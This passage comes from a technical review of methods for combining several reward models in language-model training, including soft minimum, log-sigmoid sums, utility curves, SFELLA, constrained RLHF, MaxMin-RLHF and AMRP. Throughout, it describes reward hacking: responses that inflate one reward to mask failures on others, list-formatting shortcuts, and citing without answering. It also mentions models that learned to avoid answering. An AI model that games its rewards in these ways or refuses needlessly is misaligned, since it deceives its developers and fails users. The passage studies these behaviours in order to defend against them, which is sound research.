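The transformation also makes small differences between very good responses matter less. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on the raw score favours the second by a factor of 10, compared with 1.01 after the transformation. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish such similar responses.

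#### A score's own level, or its rank among the others

The log-sigmoid curve flattens each channel's score based only on that score, so raising a channel from 3 to 4 points above its reference adds 0.03 to the sum regardless of the other channels. Under a soft minimum of three channels with k = 1, the same rise adds 0.24 if the other two are also at 3, but less than 0.001 if they are at −3.

The two rules are still closely related. When every channel is far above the reference, ln σ(x) is almost equal to −exp(−x), so the sum ranks responses in nearly the same order as a soft minimum with k = 1. When every channel is far below the reference, ln σ(x) is almost equal to x, so the log-sigmoid rule behaves like a plain sum and gives little protection against a gain in one channel making up for a loss in another.

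The rules differ in how they score the honest response and the exploit from the earlier example. Scores can be compared only within a row, because the rules use different scales.

| Rule | Honest (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Exploit (3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Hard minimum | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids, reference 0 | −1.422 | −1.435 |

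The log-sigmoid sum puts the honest response ahead by only 0.013. The exploit would win if its high score were above 3.31, whereas under the soft minimum it loses no matter how high that score is. The exploit would also win under the log-sigmoid sum if the reference were above about 0.13 instead of 0, because more of the scores would then lie on the straight part of the curve.

#### Choosing the reference

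The developer has to know what a good but achievable response would score. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference when they trained on this reward alone. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores. They lowered the references when they combined the two rewards, since responses that do well on both are harder to find. The references also take the place of weights, because a lower reference makes a reward level off sooner and shifts the training pressure to the others.

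Using a reference of 0 for every prompt made training on helpfulness worse than using the raw reward. Scores learned from preferences have no fixed zero point, so a raw score of 0 can be good on one prompt and bad on another. With standardised rewards, 0 would mean the group average on every prompt, but that average rises as the policy improves, so the scores would never settle on the flat part of the curve. Wang and colleagues did not test standardised rewards with a reference of 0.

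They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, using reward models with 220 million parameters. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. At every strength of the KL penalty they tried, training on the transformed sum produced more wins than training on the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. The gap was largest when the policy moved far from the starting model, where the raw sum led to reward hacking. When they trained on either reward alone, the transformation also reduced shortcuts such as formatting every answer as a list or telling the user to see a professional.

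The larger judge was trained on the same preference data, so it could have missed errors it shared with the smaller models. When the researchers trained on one reward at a time, a PaLM 2 model not trained on that data also preferred the transformed version. The "soft-AND" rule of Li, Woo and colleagues has the same form, but it failed in their negative-answer experiment, where yes-or-no rewards made it equivalent to a rescaled sum.

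### Curves borrowed from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, choose a curve by analogy with the value of goods. Under the *Inada conditions* in economics, more of a good always helps, each extra unit helps less, and the first units are extremely valuable to someone who has none. Their transformation has a threshold τ that marks a satisfactory score:

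f(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ, and β(r − τ) otherwise

U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln C when γ = 1

β sets the penalty for scores below the threshold, and γ sets how quickly the curve flattens above it. The straight line below the threshold means that the formula only partly follows the Inada conditions, because the penalty doesn't grow steeper as the score falls.

They trained Gemma 2B on helpfulness and harmlessness and transformed only the harmlessness reward. They chose τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1 by searching on held-out prompts. A larger Gemma model judged the trained model's responses against those of a model trained on the plain sum. They also removed each half of the transformation in turn. The win rates in the table leave out ties.

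| Version | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Flattening only (β = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Low-score penalty only (γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

The penalty for low scores seems to matter more than the flattening. The two win rates average 62.5% without flattening, compared with 63.5% for the full version. With flattening alone, the model became much less helpful because it often avoided answering. This is surprising, since flattening the harmlessness reward should give the model less reason to avoid questions. The drop in helpfulness may reflect an unstable training run.

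At γ = 1 the curve is a logarithm, which has no upper limit, so a large enough exploit can always outscore an honest response. With the selected settings applied to all three channels, the honest response in the table above would score 1.216 and the exploit 1.386. If the developer had set the threshold at 0.5, the honest response would score 0 and the exploit −0.747. Setting γ above 1 would cap what one reward can add at 1/(γ − 1).

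#### SFELLA

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, had earlier proposed a similar function, split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA):

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Above zero, SFELLA is the same curve as the Inada version with τ = 0 and γ = 1, so the exploit also scores higher under it. Below zero, it penalizes scores much more heavily. Offsetting a score of −3 on one channel takes a score of about 402 on another under the Inada settings, and about 190 million under SFELLA. SFELLA has no threshold to set, but zero has to mean "neither good nor bad" on every objective, and the objectives need sensible scales.

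Smith and colleagues tested it in *gridworlds*, small simulated maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent had one reward for finishing its task and another for avoiding side effects. In BreakableBottles, for example, it carries bottles along a corridor and may drop and break one. They mainly compared it with a thresholded rule, under which the agent first brings the side-effect reward up to a set level and only then considers the task. The table shows a score that combines the two objectives, averaged over 5,000 rounds of learning and 100 repetitions.

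| Task | Plain sum | Thresholded rule | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |

SFELLA beat the thresholded rule in three of the four tasks but failed badly in Sokoban, where the agent must push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. Multiplying the side-effect reward by 10 raised SFELLA's score there to 10.92, so the failure came from the scale of the rewards. The scores measure performance during learning, and by the end of training the thresholded rule and the best of the new functions performed almost equally well.

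In these tests, the agent applied SFELLA to its estimates of the total future reward on each objective. When the researchers applied SFELLA to each reward as it arrived, it no longer beat the thresholded rule in BreakableBottles. RVPO applies its soft minimum to the scores of each finished response, so SFELLA's more favourable results may not carry over to RVPO.

Smith and colleagues also proposed using 1 − exp(−x) for positive scores as well as negative ones. Summing this function ranks options in the same order as a soft minimum with k = 1. They point out that it gives very little weight to any improvement above 1. SFELLA's logarithm is meant to keep the agent pursuing such improvements, but it removes the cap on how much an exploited reward can add to the total. Smith and colleagues leave the purely exponential version out of their main table of scores.

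### Stopping each reward at a target

Flattening reduces the incentive to raise a high score but never reverses it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, address how to weight several reward models that each measure one aspect of a text. They train the language model to raise each reward up to a target and no further.

The target is the *proxy point*, beyond which raising the reward makes the text worse by a more trusted measure. To find it, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic text measures as a stand-in for true quality. When they trained on either reward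 alone, this average rose and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of reward values differed from the turning points found separately.

They then trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the original model while bringing the average of each reward up to its target. Training raises a reward's weight when the reward is below its target and lowers the weight when the reward is above it. In one version, the weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down, which a soft minimum can't do.

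Over five runs, the versions with and without negative weights both did better on the quality measure than training with fixed weights. The version with negative weights did slightly better by the end, perhaps because the intent reward drifted above its target in the other version. The version with negative weights was also more stable than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long.

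The method requires the developer to set accurate targets. Setting them 10% too low or too high reduced performance, and finding them takes a trusted measure of quality and several preliminary runs. Moskovitz and colleagues gave the fixed weights the same number of preliminary runs, so the comparison is fair in that respect. They also developed a version that searches for the targets within a single run, but it still needs the trusted measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a later version that works with one learned reward model and uses a "gold" model to find the target.

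A developer with such a measure could stop training when quality starts to fall, but no single stopping time suits two rewards if one has passed its proxy point while the other still has room to improve. Giving each reward its own target solves this problem.

The targets apply to averages, so they don't guarantee anything about a single response. The policy described earlier, which alternates between dangerous answers and useless ones, would meet a target of 0.5 for both helpfulness and safety.

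### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply a hard minimum to groups of people. They argue that a single reward model can't represent users who want different things, and they prove a result about the limits of training on one. They instead learn a separate reward model for each group. Their *expectation-maximisation* procedure alternates between estimating which group each preference comes from and refitting the groups' models. The policy then maximises the average reward of the group that is currently worst off:

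maximise over policies: min over groups g of E[r_g]

Suppose 90% of users like short answers and 10% like detailed ones. A policy that always answers briefly might score 0.9 with the majority and 0.1 with the minority, for an average of 0.82. A policy that scores 0.6 with both groups has a lower average, but MaxMin-RLHF ranks it higher because its worst-off group scores 0.6 instead of 0.1.

*MPO* (2025) relates this objective to the weighted sum. If an opponent chooses the weights to make the weighted sum of the groups' average rewards as low as possible, the sum equals the average reward of the worst-off group. The derivation of the soft minimum uses a similar opponent, but that one is penalized for concentrating the weights on one group, and it chooses weights for each response instead of one set for the whole policy.

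The developer has to decide how many groups to look for and needs preference data that include every group, since a group missing from the data gets no protection. The method also does little about exploitation within a group, because the group's reward model may itself let style make up for errors. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the method worked in experiments with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 when preferences were diverse.

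### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but recalculate its weights as training proceeds. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), tracks a running average μᵢ for each reward, along with its standard deviation σᵢ and its latest change Δᵢ. From these it computes three signals, shown here with the settings for the mathematics runs:

shortfall: Sᵢ = softplus(5(μ̄ − μᵢ))

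volatility: Vᵢ = 1 + σᵢ/(μᵢ + 0.001)

progress: Pᵢ = softplus(−5Δᵢ)

Here μ̄ is the average of the μᵢ over all rewards, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + exp(x)) is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. A reward gets more weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot relative to its average, or has stopped improving. AMRP multiplies the three signals and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

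Suppose accuracy, format and length are yes-or-no rewards with steady averages of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95. The weights are then 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 for each of the others. A correct answer that fails on format and length, [1,0,0], scores 2.87, while a short, well-formatted wrong answer, [0,1,1], scores 0.13. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 1 and the wrong one 2.

This addresses the failure in Yuan and colleagues' diagnostic run, where easy rewards crowded out accuracy. The table shows average results, in percent, on three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with GRPO. DRBO is an earlier method that adjusts the weights using a single signal.

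| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, favouring low rewards | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, favouring improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP had the highest accuracy and was the only method to improve on the untrained model, but it scored about 24 points lower on format and 25 points lower on length than fixed weights. On AIME, the hardest benchmark, accuracy rose from 6.8% to 32.0%, while format fell from 93.4% to 42.7%. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need long solutions, which often reach the 3,000-token limit before the model can close the answer block and so lose both the format and length rewards.

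That is a good trade if accuracy matters most, but not if other software has to read every answer. AMRP doesn't account for this difference on its own, but developers can multiply its weights by fixed priorities. The trade-off also depends on the model. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.6%, while format and length each fell by less than a point.

AMRP also raised accuracy when Yuan and colleagues combined it with other algorithms, from 52.5% to 57.2% with GDPO and from 54.3% to 57.8% with PPO. In a question-answering test with rewards for correctness and citations, it improved both for Llama-3.1-8B, raising correctness from 37.4% to 65.7%. Fixed weights had encouraged answers that cited the right document without answering the question. The gains were less than one point in a test with rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, where the three rewards were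 closely correlated and there was little imbalance to fix.

The main results come from single runs, and it is unclear how much each signal contributes. Removing the progress signal lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks from 60.7% to 57.1%. Yet this signal should hardly affect the weights. If a reward's average in one batch is 0.1 above its running average, the running average rises by 0.01, which lowers the signal by less than 4%. The drop in accuracy may therefore be mostly chance. Accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% across the settings Yuan and colleagues tried, and the default settings scored highest. Even the lowest score was well above the 37.5% for fixed weights.

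AMRP doesn't require a threshold or a trusted evaluation, but it assumes that all rewards have comparable scales. It also uses the same weights for every response at a given step, so a strong score can make up for weak ones. With three rewards, the honest response (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) beats the exploit (3, 0, 0) only if the exploited reward's weight is below 0.5. AMRP lowers that weight only after the exploit has raised the reward's average, whereas a soft minimum limits the gain starting with the first response that uses the exploit. If an exploitable reward starts low, AMRP gives it extra weight, much as a soft minimum does.

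### Which methods have met in experiments

None of the language-model experiments in this section includes a soft minimum for comparison, so they can't show whether it works better than these alternatives.

| Method | What it was compared with |
|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid sum | Weighted sums of the raw rewards |
| Inada transformation | The plain sum |
| SFELLA | The plain sum, a thresholded rule and other curves, in gridworlds |
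| Constrained training | PPO with fixed weights, and a penalty for missing the targets |
| AMRP | Fixed weights and DRBO |

Montero and colleagues don't provide the missing comparison, since their baselines included none of these methods. Comparing results across the papers wouldn't help either, because the models, rewards and tests are too different.

These methods can be combined. In their molecule experiments, Gao and colleagues got better results by flattening each reward before taking the soft minimum. AMRP's weights could also go inside the average in the soft minimum formula, although Yuan and colleagues tested them only in sums. The weights would then reflect the state of training, while the soft minimum would still be sensitive to each response's weak points.
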